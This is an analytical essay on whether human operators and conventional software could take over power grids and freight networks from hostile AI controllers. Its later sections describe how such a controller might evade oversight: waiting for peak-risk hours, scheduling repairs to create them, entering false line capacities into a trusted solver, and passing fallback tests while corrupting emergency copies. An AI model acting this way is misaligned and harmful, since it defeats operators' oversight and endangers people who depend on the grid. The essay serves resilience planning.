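# Whether conventional software and human operators could replace AI infrastructure controllers

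## What AI controls in infrastructure and why replacing it matters

Power grids, freight networks and industrial plants run on layers of automatic control, supervised by people. An AI controller is a machine-learning system, including an agent built on a language model, whose outputs set or directly shape how such physical infrastructure operates. If AI controllers turned against the people who rely on them, those people would need another way to keep electricity flowing and goods moving. The two candidates are human operators and conventional software, meaning control or planning software whose rules or mathematical model people wrote and can inspect. Whether they could take over affects how much power people would hold in a conflict with AI systems.

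### Electricity as a lever over AI

AI systems run on computers that need a great deal of electricity, and people can in principle cut it off. Some writers on AI policy have proposed using this dependence as a safeguard. Governments could make very large data centres disclose what they run before a utility connects them, make extra capacity conditional on safety checks, and interrupt supply in an emergency. Interruption has a legal precedent in Hydro-Québec's tariff for blockchain computing, which lets the utility order customers to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

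Cutting the power would not always shut down an AI system. A data centre with its own gas turbines can keep running through a power cut, and a company with sites in several countries can move the work elsewhere. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about AI risk, stresses how hard it is to get companies to turn off a source of revenue. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay that grew out of a discussion at the British foreign ministry, lists dependence among six properties that make a system hard to switch off. Removing a system that other valuable things depend on damages them, which gives the people who rely on them a reason to resist.

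All of this assumes that people run the grid. Leverage reversal is the worry that, once AI runs it, people lose the power to cut AI off from electricity and supplies, and AI gains the power to cut people off. The label is not a standard one, but bargaining theory supplies its parts. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Let θ be the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, and γ the loss people could inflict on it if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of its full output. Let x be the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI with no concern for people will prefer a deal that leaves them better off than that only if

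x < 1 − θ + γ

The term 1 − θ is how much the AI depends on people, and γ is what people can threaten. An indifferent AI gives up no more than it would lose by refusing.

Electricity that only people can deliver keeps θ low. The model also includes δ, the fraction of their earlier welfare that people lose if bargaining fails. If an AI runs the power supply instead, it depends on people less (θ rises) and can black them out (δ rises). Mohseni proves that neither change can increase the share people get in an agreement. He assumes rather than proves that AI will grow more independent, and an AI that dispatches generators would still need someone to repair lines and deliver fuel, so the reversal could be partial. Leverage in the model also requires a chokepoint, because suppliers lose their bargaining power if an AI can buy the same input from several identical ones. This is the gas-turbine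 problem again.

A reversal can begin without an attack. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how human influence could erode as competitive pressure leads organisations to hand one function after another to machines, without any coordinated attempt to take power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that such an organisation can keep legal authority and physical access and still find it increasingly hard to intervene, because it has nothing to replace the controller with.

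A fallback is the software, equipment and people that take over a function when its usual controller is removed. In the model, a fallback affects δ. If operators can disconnect an AI controller and keep most of the power on, the threat of a blackout is much weaker. The question here is only whether something else could run the system. How likely AI is to turn hostile and who would win the wider conflict are separate questions, though some writers argue that a large enough population of AI systems could secure its own servers against shutdown.

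### The control layers of a power grid

Generation on a grid has to match consumption at every moment. Any mismatch changes the frequency, which grids hold near 60 hertz in North America and 50 in most of the world. Several controllers work at once, on different time scales, to keep generation and consumption matched. Suppose, for example, that a transformer fault knocks out a 1,000-megawatt (MW) power station.

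Protection relays act first. They measure current and voltage at a piece of equipment and trip the circuit breakers when the readings match a fault. Detection and disconnection together usually take about a tenth of a second or less, which is too fast for a person to do the job. Engineers choose the settings in advance, and the relay runs the logic itself, without involving a control room.

With the station gone, the remaining generators supply the missing energy out of their own rotation, which slows them and pulls the frequency down. Within seconds their governors respond. A governor is a controller on the turbine that admits more steam or water as frequency falls, according to a fixed rule:

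extra output = (drop in frequency ÷ normal frequency) × rated output ÷ R

Here R is the "droop" setting, typically 5%. If frequency on a 60-hertz grid falls by 0.05 hertz, a 500 MW turbine therefore adds about 8 MW, ignoring the small dead band within which governors do not respond. Many machines responding together stop the fall, but they do not return frequency to normal, because each adds output only while frequency stays low.

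Automatic generation control (AGC) closes the remaining gap. This is control-room software that sends adjustments to selected generators every few seconds, and the full correction takes minutes. In North America it works from the area control error:

ACE = (actual − scheduled net export) − 10 × B × (actual − scheduled frequency)

B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, for how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency. Suppose B is −200 and, after the accident, the neighbours' governors are sending in 900 MW and frequency is 0.05 hertz low. The error is then −900 − 100, or −1,000 MW, which matches the lost station's output. The area that had the accident therefore has to make up the loss, and the neighbours' help fades as that area raises its own output.

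None of this takes much account of cost. Economic dispatch does. It is the calculation that sets each generator's output at least cost within the grid's limits, and the organised American markets run it about every five minutes. If Cᵢ(Pᵢ) is the cost of running generator i at output Pᵢ, and D is expected demand, a solver has to

minimise Σ Cᵢ(Pᵢ), subject to Σ Pᵢ = D

while also respecting each generator's minimum and maximum and the capacity of each power line. (The real calculation also allows for energy lost in the lines.) Where no limit gets in the way, the answer has every generator running at the same marginal cost.

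Dispatch can only use plants that are already running, and a large steam plant may need many hours to start. Day-ahead scheduling therefore decides which plants to run in each hour of the following day and how much spare capacity to hold, including the capacity AGC uses after the accident. The on-or-off choices make this problem harder to solve than dispatch, but conventional optimisation solvers handle it too.

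The dispatcher works above all of these layers, directing generators and power lines in real time on a scale of minutes to hours. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describes the dispatcher's two main tools. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) brings measurements to the control room and carries commands back. The energy management system (EMS) uses those measurements to estimate the state of the grid and test what would happen if another line or generator failed. Transmission operators in North America must pass an exam set by the continent's reliability body and train on their own network. They were still mainly responsible for decisions when the report was published. After the accident, the dispatcher checks whether the grid could survive a second loss, starts reserve plants, calls neighbouring grid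 operators, and in the worst case orders some customers disconnected.

Because the control layers work on different time scales, a slow layer can stop without immediately stopping the fast ones. If economic dispatch fails, generators hold their last settings while governors and AGC absorb small changes, and staff have some minutes to find a substitute before demand drifts too far from the plan. If the relays fail, staff have no time to find one. So it matters a great deal which layer an AI controller occupies. In most grids, relays, governors, AGC and dispatch still run on conventional software, and machine learning is used mainly for forecasting.

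### The same layers in logistics

Freight and warehousing have similar layers of control. The lowest layer controls individual machines in fractions of a second. It includes the controls for a truck's brakes, a crane's motor and a warehouse robot's steering, and the railway signalling that keeps two trains off the same piece of track. The next layer assigns tasks over seconds to minutes, such as which robot fetches which pallet or which driver takes the next order. Routing works over minutes to hours, while crew rosters, timetables and the choice of which depots serve which customers change over days to months. Rule-based software, optimisation solvers and human planners all handle parts of this work, in proportions that differ widely between companies.

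A fallback system for logistics can be slow to take over and still do its job because, unlike a power grid, a freight network can pause. Trucks can stop at the roadside, containers can sit in a yard, and warehouses exist to hold stock. A freight network that stops for an hour can usually resume where it left off, though delay costs money, spoils food and, if it lasts long enough, kills people. A grid that loses its balance may collapse within seconds or minutes, and operators then have to restart it piece by piece. Process plants fall in between. Many can shut down safely, but restarting takes time and an emergency stop can damage equipment.

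### Forecasting, advising and commanding

AI systems that are said to "run" a grid do very different things. Some forecast load, which is how much electricity customers will use. For example, a model predicts 30,000 MW for six o'clock tomorrow evening, and that number enters the day-ahead schedule. A shorter forecast, for the next few minutes, becomes the demand term D in the dispatch calculation. A forecasting model sends no orders to generators, but if its forecast enters dispatch without anyone reviewing it, the model in effect determines how much generation will run and counts as an AI controller.

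The same model might instead advise the dispatcher, warning of a shortfall and suggesting starting a gas turbine, which the dispatcher could accept or refuse. If the software sends the start order itself, it is commanding. Choi and colleagues designed their control-room assistant to advise. It would read procedures, propose actions and simulate the results, but a person would make the final decision because the assistant is neither legally accountable nor able to carry out its own suggestions.

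The distinction between advising and commanding is clear in principle but easily lost in a busy control room. Sienicki and Sienicki note that approval protects little unless the reviewer has the information, competence and time to judge, and can really refuse. A dispatcher who has accepted every suggestion for two years is no longer an independent check on the system. That dispatcher may also have lost the skill to make these decisions, which affects whether people could take the function back.

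A second, independent distinction is between layering and replacing. Layering means adding AI on top of an older control system that stays in service and can run without it. Replacing means giving AI a function and then removing the software, equipment or staff that used to perform it. Before machine learning, a utility might have forecast load with a formula that its engineers fitted to temperature, hour and day of the week. If that formula still runs every hour beside the new model, and someone still refits it each season, the AI is a layer, and disconnecting it reduces accuracy but changes little else. If the utility has cancelled the software licence, dropped the data feed and moved the forecasters to other work, it has replaced the old method.

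Some cases fall between having a working fallback and having none. Suppose the old forecasting formula is still on a server but nobody has refitted it for five years, during which the region gained a great deal of rooftop solar and several data centres. An auditor would probably record a fallback, but a dispatcher who switched to it on a hot evening would get a forecast that didn't account for those changes.

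Infrastructure can sometimes keep running even when an AI system has to be replaced completely. For example, an operator can make a crude load forecast with almost no software by taking the demand from the same hour a week ago and correcting it by hand for the weather. If this raised the typical error from 2% to 5%, the error on a 30,000 MW evening would grow from 600 MW to 1,500 MW. The operator would then have to pay to keep another 900 MW of generation on standby or accept a greater risk of a shortage. This is degraded operation, which means running on a fallback with lower output, efficiency or safety margin than usual. A fallback can perform worse than the AI and still be adequate if it prevents collapse and people can tolerate its drawbacks.

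Layering can also apply to the software rather than the staff. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) recommends a design in which a language model interprets the request and calls the tools, a trusted solver does the arithmetic, and a separate check tests the result against physical limits before an operator sees it. The paper's test of electric-car charging schedules supports keeping the solver. An agent that called a conventional solver cut unmet energy by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a language model working alone. If the language model is removed from such a design, the solver remains. But engineers now set up the cases, run the tools and interpret the output by hand, and if the agent does all of that for a decade, the utility may have nobody left who can use the solver.

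### Failed controllers and hostile ones

Engineers have long planned for controllers that fail. A failed forecasting model, for example, returns nothing, or returns 3,000 MW when the answer should be near 30,000 MW. Staff notice and switch to another method, and the broken model does nothing to stop them. Some failures are harder to notice, but they do not adapt to what staff do about them.

A hostile controller is one that works against its operators. The term describes only its behavior. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that catastrophic harm requires neither consciousness nor an intention to hurt anyone, and a system that pursues a badly chosen objective and resists correction would pose the same practical problem as one that meant harm. A hostile forecasting model might stay accurate for months and then underpredict demand by 2% on the hottest evenings of the year. An error that size is within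 the normal range, so it would raise no alarm, but it would leave the grid short of power when there is no spare capacity. If an older formula were still running alongside the model, staff could at least compare the two forecasts.

Backups also protect less against an adversary than against independent failures. If a controller and its fallback each fail on 1% of days, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one day in ten thousand. An adversary that can reach both can alter the fallback's settings beforehand and wait, which brings the chance of losing both close to the chance of losing one. What an AI controller could tamper with depends on its connections to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. For example, an agent with an engineer's password has many more ways to corrupt a relay than a forecasting model that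 can only write one number to one file.

RAND, the American research organisation, has published an extreme scenario in which AI has control of robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little research addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework that divides the task into response (containing the system and neutralising the threat) and resilience (preparing infrastructure and institutions). Fallbacks for a grid seem to belong under resilience, but containment also depends on them, because an operator with no substitute for a controller will hesitate to isolate it, and the delay gives the controller an advantage.

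Whether a substitute would work depends first on what AI has replaced, since an older system that still runs needs only to be switched back to full duty. Where AI has replaced the old system, a substitute would work only if older software can handle a modern grid or freight network and enough trained people remain to run what the software cannot. The software and staff might seem adequate in an ordinary outage but still fail if the AI controller had access to the backups for months before anyone became suspicious. The length of the outage also matters, because a control room that can work by telephone for an afternoon may not be able to do so for a winter.

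## The case that older software and people could take over

Power grids, railways and refineries ran for decades without machine learning, and people who think older software and human operators could take over from AI controllers start from that fact. Most of the engineers, security agencies and policy writers whose arguments they use were thinking of unreliable AI, so an argument can be sound for a controller that fails but not for one that resists being replaced.

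### AI as an added layer

On this view, utilities and plant owners mostly added AI to control systems that already worked, to save fuel or catch faults earlier. If they disconnect it, they lose those benefits, and dispatchers go back to the methods their predecessors used.

Some support comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with other American agencies and partners in six other countries. The document sorts examples of AI use by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels.

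| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records | Predicting maintenance needs, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, threat detection |

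Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data exported from the control network. Most of these uses forecast, warn or advise, and a plant can lose them without losing control of its equipment. At level 1, however, a model inside a local controller may act on a machine directly. The list includes both established and potential uses and doesn't show how common each is. A white paper from NERC, North America's grid reliability body, and surveys of utilities are better evidence of that.

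The layers are also getting harder to separate. CISA notes that some control devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, and it expects more devices whose AI can modify control. Owners can disable the built-in AI only if the manufacturer has provided a way, so CISA advises buyers to negotiate for one.

Some AI functions also have no older method to go back to. Suppose a utility has connected 50,000 home batteries and an AI controller has scheduled them from the first day. If the controller were disconnected, the dispatcher could leave the batteries idle and run the rest of the grid as before. That might be fine in mild weather but not in a heatwave.

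### Slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous

If AI spreads slowly through control rooms, more of the old equipment and staff will still be there when people need them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will generally spread slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, deciding to use those products, and diffusion, in which use spreads and organisations change to fit. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not cause a sudden change in a hospital or control room. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, and diffusion to stay slow wherever errors have serious consequences.

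Their main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. In most cases the organisations used decades-old statistical methods, usually a regression on a few hand-picked inputs. More complex methods were rare, and none of the organisations used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

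Safety is a major reason, they argue, because the harder a model is to understand, the harder it is to predict from tests how it will behave in use. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Safety also slowed the development of self-driving cars. The game-playing program AlphaZero could learn by playing itself for a few hours, but cars needed over two decades of trials because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe before the next could be bigger.

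Energy companies give similar reasons for caution. POWER Magazine's *No Boots on Deck* points out that an algorithm whose answer varies a little each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant, where one wrong step in restarting an offshore field can lose a week of production. Certification is another obstacle. CISA warns that AI may not meet the safety standards for industrial equipment, and that auditors may struggle to trace its decisions. OE Digital's *DNV Calls for Stronger AI Assurance in Energy Grids* reports DNV's view that doubts about data quality, governance and model behaviour are still slowing the move beyond pilot projects. DNV has an interest in promoting this view because it sells assurance services, but the view is consistent with the other sources.

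Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that none of this depends on AI progress stalling. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits on AI are external and AI can't remove them by improving its own design. As an example of slow institutional change, they noted that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) described a paper they co-wrote that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged.

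It is unclear how far this applies to a grid, because the 50 applications concern judgements about people, and a utility forecasting load does not face the same law or the same kind of error. A bigger problem is that slow diffusion only delays replacement, as the history of electrification in *AI as Normal Technology* illustrates. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. The gains came once owners had redesigned whole factories around production lines, and those factories could not easily have gone back to steam. If AI follows the same course, utilities will benefit most when they reorganise around it, and they would retire the old methods at that point. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on an online forum, makes the related objection that a slow transformation can still be unlike any earlier one.

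Slow adoption is good evidence that much of the older control equipment exists now and will exist for some years, but it is weaker evidence about 2045. Adoption surveys can also mislead here because they count how many utilities have started using AI, while a fallback depends on how many have stopped using the older equipment.

### GridMind and the solver underneath

Some designers deliberately keep conventional software underneath AI, as Rojas and colleagues recommend. GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, applies that design to grid studies (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025). For example, an engineer can ask it to raise the demand at one point on a test grid to 50 MW and solve the grid again.

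1. The language model works out which grid, which location and what change the engineer means, and plans the calculations.
2. It sends a structured request to pandapower, an open-source program for power-system studies, naming the function to run and the inputs.
3. Pandapower solves the optimal power flow, a fuller version of economic dispatch that also models voltages and the way power divides among the lines.
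4. GridMind checks the result. The solver must have converged, supply and demand must agree to within 0.0001 "per unit" (0.01 MW on the usual 100 MW base), and voltages and line flows must be within limits.
5. If a check fails, the agent adjusts the solver's tolerances, tries another algorithm or asks the engineer what was meant.
6. The language model explains the answer, taking each number from the stored solver output, and GridMind saves the record so that someone can trace it later.

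A second agent tests what would happen if equipment failed. It removes one line at a time, has pandapower recalculate the flows, and ranks the lines by how much trouble their loss would cause.

Jin and colleagues tested six language models, and all six solved the optimal power flow for a 118-node test grid every time. Because the models differ considerably, this suggests the accuracy comes from the solver, pandapower. That is encouraging for anyone planning a fallback, because pandapower gives the same answer to the same inputs whoever calls it. *GridMind*, Argonne National Laboratory's own account of the system, presents it as a co-pilot that does not replace operators. Control engineers have a related idea in the Simplex architecture, where a simple trusted controller takes over from a complex one that misbehaves.

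One of the paper's published runs should temper this. Demand was 4,242 MW, but generation was only 3,868.4 MW. The agent reported good convergence, flagged the 373.6 MW gap, suggested that it might be a mismatch in how the program reported its totals, and advised the user to check. Argonne says that GridMind verifies all results before users see them, but this one reached the user with a gap tens of thousands of times the stated tolerance. The warning was useful only to someone who understands power flow well enough to find the cause.

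The other result was a ranking of the most critical lines. Five of the six models listed the same five lines and put the worst overload at 137%. GPT-5 Mini listed a slightly different set and put the worst overload at 165%. All six had the same solver, so the difference must have come from the calculations each model ran or how it interpreted the output. A hostile agent could exploit its control over these steps. If it entered a line's capacity as 400 MW when the line can carry only 300 MW, the solver would calculate correctly from the false capacity, and every number in the report would still trace back to a trusted tool.

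GridMind could also speed up the loss of staff who can use a solver unaided. Jin and colleagues built it because conventional tools require specialised programming and extensive setup, and the more it lowers that barrier, the fewer engineers will need to learn to use those tools directly. According to POWER Magazine, experienced operators are already retiring faster than they can pass on what they know. It is also unknown whether GridMind, an early prototype, would work on a national network, which has far more nodes than the 300 in its largest test grid.

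### Official guidance on a way back

CISA and its partners ask infrastructure owners to prepare for losing an AI system by building failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They want owners to set thresholds for switching back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a safety limit, and to explain in their incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies also want owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

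In their guidance, the agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI may cause workers to lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend written procedures and training that maintains those skills, including checking the AI against other evidence such as a voltage reading, a vibration sensor or a worker's own senses.

The document imposes no legal requirements, and its disclaimer describes every action under it as voluntary. It shows what security agencies in seven countries consider good practice. This is some evidence that a fallback is technically reasonable, but not that any particular utility has one. The warning about skills could count against the optimistic view, since the agencies evidently think skill loss is likely enough to plan for.

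Most of the guidance also doesn't cover a hostile controller. Under the guidance, owners should prepare for attacks on an AI system and for its failure, but the incident-planning advice doesn't mention an attack by the AI itself. A threshold detects visible deterioration in a model's outputs, so it would miss a hostile controller that kept its errors within the normal range.

### What the view needs against a hostile controller

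Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) themselves limit how far slow adoption can reassure anyone about attacks. In a May post in *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that their diffusion argument is about jobs and the economy. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They mean people misusing AI, but the point applies equally to an AI system that breaks into a control network whose owner, out of caution, never installed it.

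They remain optimistic, and think people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. But they recommend defending against misuse through resilience, meaning protections spread across society, and they say governments have been reluctant to pay for it. On that reasoning, utilities and governments have to build and maintain a working fallback, and can't assume that slow adoption will leave them one.

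If a utility's engineers conclude that the agent preparing cases for their dispatch solver is working against them, they need a way to cut it off that doesn't depend on its cooperation, and they have to revoke every password it holds. They also need a network model, relay settings and demand data that the agent could never edit, or clean copies from before it had access. Some of the engineers must have run the solver by hand recently enough to do it under pressure, and the solver has to cope with the grid as it is now. If other utilities bought the same agent, they'll all be short of staff at the same time and can't lend each other engineers. The utility has to operate this way until someone supplies a controller that people trust.

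CISA's advice on network design would make the clean copies more likely. The agency prefers to push data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. A forecasting model that receives data over a one-way link has no direct path to the relay settings or the old dispatch software, and staff can work without it if they notice that its forecasts have gone bad. But an AI that sends commands needs a connection into the control network, so one-way links can't protect the fallback from the controllers that would do the most damage.

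## The case that older software and people could not take over

People who doubt that older software and human operators could take over make two independent arguments. The erosion argument is that utilities and freight companies will let their fallbacks decay because the AI works so well, so the old software and staff will be gone by the time anyone needs them. The sabotage argument is that a hostile controller would disable the fallback before anyone knew it was hostile. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, touched on both in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that in a future where people have delegated most work to a vast number of AI systems, they could not undo it because "you don't have any other options" and because the AI "could clearly stop you".

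Erosion can happen without a hostile AI, but it takes years and is a danger only where AI is replacing an older system. Sabotage requires a hostile AI with some route to the fallback. It could happen within weeks of installation, even on a grid where AI is only a layer on top of the older system. A utility that funds its old control room generously has addressed erosion but may have done nothing about sabotage.

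### How a fallback decays

With AI forecasts, the utility with an evening demand of 30,000 MW can hold 900 MW less generation on standby than a crude manual method would require, which saves a lot of money.

In 2016, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) publishes without endorsing each piece, cites this example. It argues that an unprecedented gain of this kind becomes the next year's baseline, and that nobody goes back to the old way unless they have to.

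Competitors then follow. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other acts at once, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more, provided the AI beats human traders. *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly predicts that companies in general will be at a serious disadvantage if they insist on close human oversight. Haulage firms, and power generators that bid against each other, face this pressure directly. A grid operator with a local monopoly doesn't, although its regulator can compare its costs with those of neighbouring operators.

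Once everyone at a utility relies on the AI's forecast, the utility is paying for the old method to produce one that nobody uses. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. AI also makes it cheaper to leave old software, because it can convert the data and rebuild the connections. The same tools could make it cheaper to return, if the old software still exists. Sometimes installing the AI may also mean removing older equipment. CISA notes that many industrial sites rely on old devices without standard data formats, and that owners may have to redesign their systems to bring AI in securely. A plant that replaces its controllers so that an AI can read them may lose the devices its staff knew how to run by hand.

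The staff may start to disappear even earlier. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which companies stop training people for a task, and people stop learning it, because they expect AI to take it over. A company that expects to automate its control room's dispatch in five years has little reason to train new dispatchers now. If the AI then arrives late, the company is short of dispatchers and wants the AI even more. The human fallback can therefore begin to weaken while the AI is still on trial, when an adoption survey would record no AI in use.

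In the last step, the utility uses up the margin the AI has freed. After several years of small forecasting errors, the 900 MW of extra plant looks idle, so the utility closes it or lets new data centres connect. Returning to manual forecasting, which would have been expensive but possible before, now means a shortage on some evenings, because the plants that would have covered the larger errors are closed or supplying the data centres. This seems to me the hardest part to reverse. A utility can reinstall software in days and retrain people in months or years, but to restore the margin it also has to build power stations or cut off customers.

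None of these works documents a real utility going through the whole sequence, so the sequence remains a prediction. Each step is plausible on its own, but a company could stop at any of them.

### Who depends on whom

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about how much large systems depend on people, while *Can't we just unplug it?* is about the reverse. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century. If AI does the work instead, that reason to look after people weakens. In the extreme case, the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that people need to survive, because other activities pay better.

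The paper is about whole economies, cultures and states, so applying it to control rooms is an extension, but a similar logic seems to hold. The paper observes that police and soldiers can refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its citizens. Dispatchers can also refuse an order, such as one to black out a district. A grid that no longer needs dispatchers has lost both that check and its human fallback.

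In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut discusses how much people depend on the system. He coins the word "un-unpluggability" for whatever makes a system hard to switch off, and compares the dependence people might develop on AI with their dependence on energy production, supply chains and banks that are "too big to fail". An AI that runs a power grid would be a stronger case than any of these analogies, because removing it would put at risk a service that people already cannot do without.

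He also says that developers have a reason to make customers dependent, at least while they are competing for market share. He expects this dependence to be one of the first obstacles to unplugging AI, well before AI systems can defend themselves, and he thinks emotional attachment may matter as much as economics. But he says it is hard to predict how much society will come to depend on AI, or in what ways. One of his remedies is to plan how to limit the damage when a dangerous system has to be removed. Such a plan is a fallback, so his essay supports building one early but does not prove that it would fail.

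Even if a fallback would work, someone must be willing to order its use. The MIRI essay argues that people never accept going backwards. If a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200, removing the AI looks like killing 100 patients a week, even though the old figure was acceptable a year earlier. The essay also cites the American government's response to Thomas Edison's death in 1931, when it considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

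The hospital example is persuasive only while the AI works. Once an AI controller is visibly causing blackouts, removing it no longer sacrifices its benefits, because it has stopped providing them. The decision is harder earlier, when a few engineers are suspicious but everything still works. A minister would then have to accept a definite loss, perhaps rolling blackouts in a heatwave, to prevent a harm that many experts would call imaginary.

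### Regulation, competition and public opposition

Grid operators can reply to the erosion argument that the law doesn't let them drop backups whenever they like. Many are regulated monopolies that recover approved costs from their customers, so they can pay for an unused system without losing business to a cheaper rival. In North America they already have to keep backup arrangements in case they lose the main control centre, so binding rules of this kind are possible.

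But those rules are meant for fires and equipment failures. A second control centre that runs the same AI does not help if the AI is the problem, and CISA's advice to keep a way back is voluntary. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that rules requiring human oversight will mostly be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it, and countries that enforce it may fall behind countries that don't. I think falling behind is less of a worry for a grid than for a software company, because a grid cannot move abroad. Evasion is the more serious problem. A utility could keep the old dispatch software, pass an annual inspection, and quietly stop training anyone to use it.

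Competition could also encourage companies to keep fallbacks, because customers leave a company that cannot survive an outage. Suppose a backup costs a freight company $2 million a year, and a long outage without it would cost $50 million. The backup saves money if such outages happen more than once every 25 years. A company whose AI scheduler crashes every few years will therefore keep its planners, and planners who have worked through crashes would also be useful against a hostile system.

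That incentive gets weaker as the AI gets more reliable, and it may fail completely in an AI takeover. No company has experienced a takeover, so managers will probably put the chance of one near zero. If every freight company has bought the same AI, they may all stop on the same day, and a company with no backup would then lose no business to its rivals. Electric utilities also have less reason to prepare because their customers bear most of the losses from a blackout.

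Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more general objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar paper for describing only feedback loops that make matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, though people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He borrows a historian of war's metaphor that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. On this view, a blackout that the public blamed on AI might lead to protests, strikes by control-room staff and a law requiring utilities to keep the older system.

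The complaint is somewhat unfair to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which directly considers whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues they might not, because companies can spend some of their AI profits on shaping policy and public opinion. But Jedlička is right that opposition could change the outcome, and a blackout is much easier to notice than a slow loss of cultural influence. He also lists lock-in among the social mechanisms that scenarios should include. Because of lock-in, a backup law passed in the next few years might last for decades, but so might a grid that utilities have rebuilt around AI.

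The erosion argument would look wrong if utilities that had used AI controllers for ten years could still run the grid without them for a full day at high demand. It would look weaker if utilities kept enough reserve for the old method's larger errors, or kept hiring trainee dispatchers as the AI improved. A regulator's refusal to let a utility retire its older software would be better evidence against the argument than a general statement that backups matter.

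### A hostile controller that waits

For the sabotage argument, the usual starting point is a claim about numbers. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, because there could be so many of them. He assumes that training the first AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers used for training could then supply

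10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run several hundred million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The figures are deliberately rough and assume that such an AI arrives around 2036. If the copies earn money and rent more computers, their number grows.

Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that these systems coordinate against people "for some weird reason" and leaves the question of why to other posts. In his scenario they mostly behave well while their number and influence grow, like a discontented population that doesn't revolt until it has a real chance of succeeding. There are scattered incidents, but not enough to make the world stop using AI.

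Very little of the post concerns infrastructure. He mentions AI systems that operate cars, robots and weapons, and he lists infiltrating the world's computers to disable or control other people's equipment as one of several routes to victory. He does not discuss power grids, dispatchers or backup software. The discussion of fallbacks below therefore extends his argument, and it relies more on his premises about patience, concealment and coordination than on the exact number of AI systems.

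A hostile controller could do more harm by waiting, because a grid is more vulnerable at some times than at others. Suppose a grid is dangerously short of spare capacity for 20 hours a year, on the hottest evenings, when some power stations are also out for repair. A random failure has about a 0.2% chance of falling in those hours. A hostile controller can wait for them, and if it schedules the repairs, it can help create them. A fallback that would cope for almost all of the year might therefore fail when the controller attacks.

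An AI system that concealed its actions would undermine tests of whether a fallback works. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that make a company's servers appear busy with profitable work while using them for something else. An AI agent in a control room might prepare the data for a quarterly test of the old dispatch software. It could supply a correct model of the network on test days and leave false line capacities in the copy that staff would load in an emergency. The tests would succeed, but the software would overload the utility's lines when staff relied on it.

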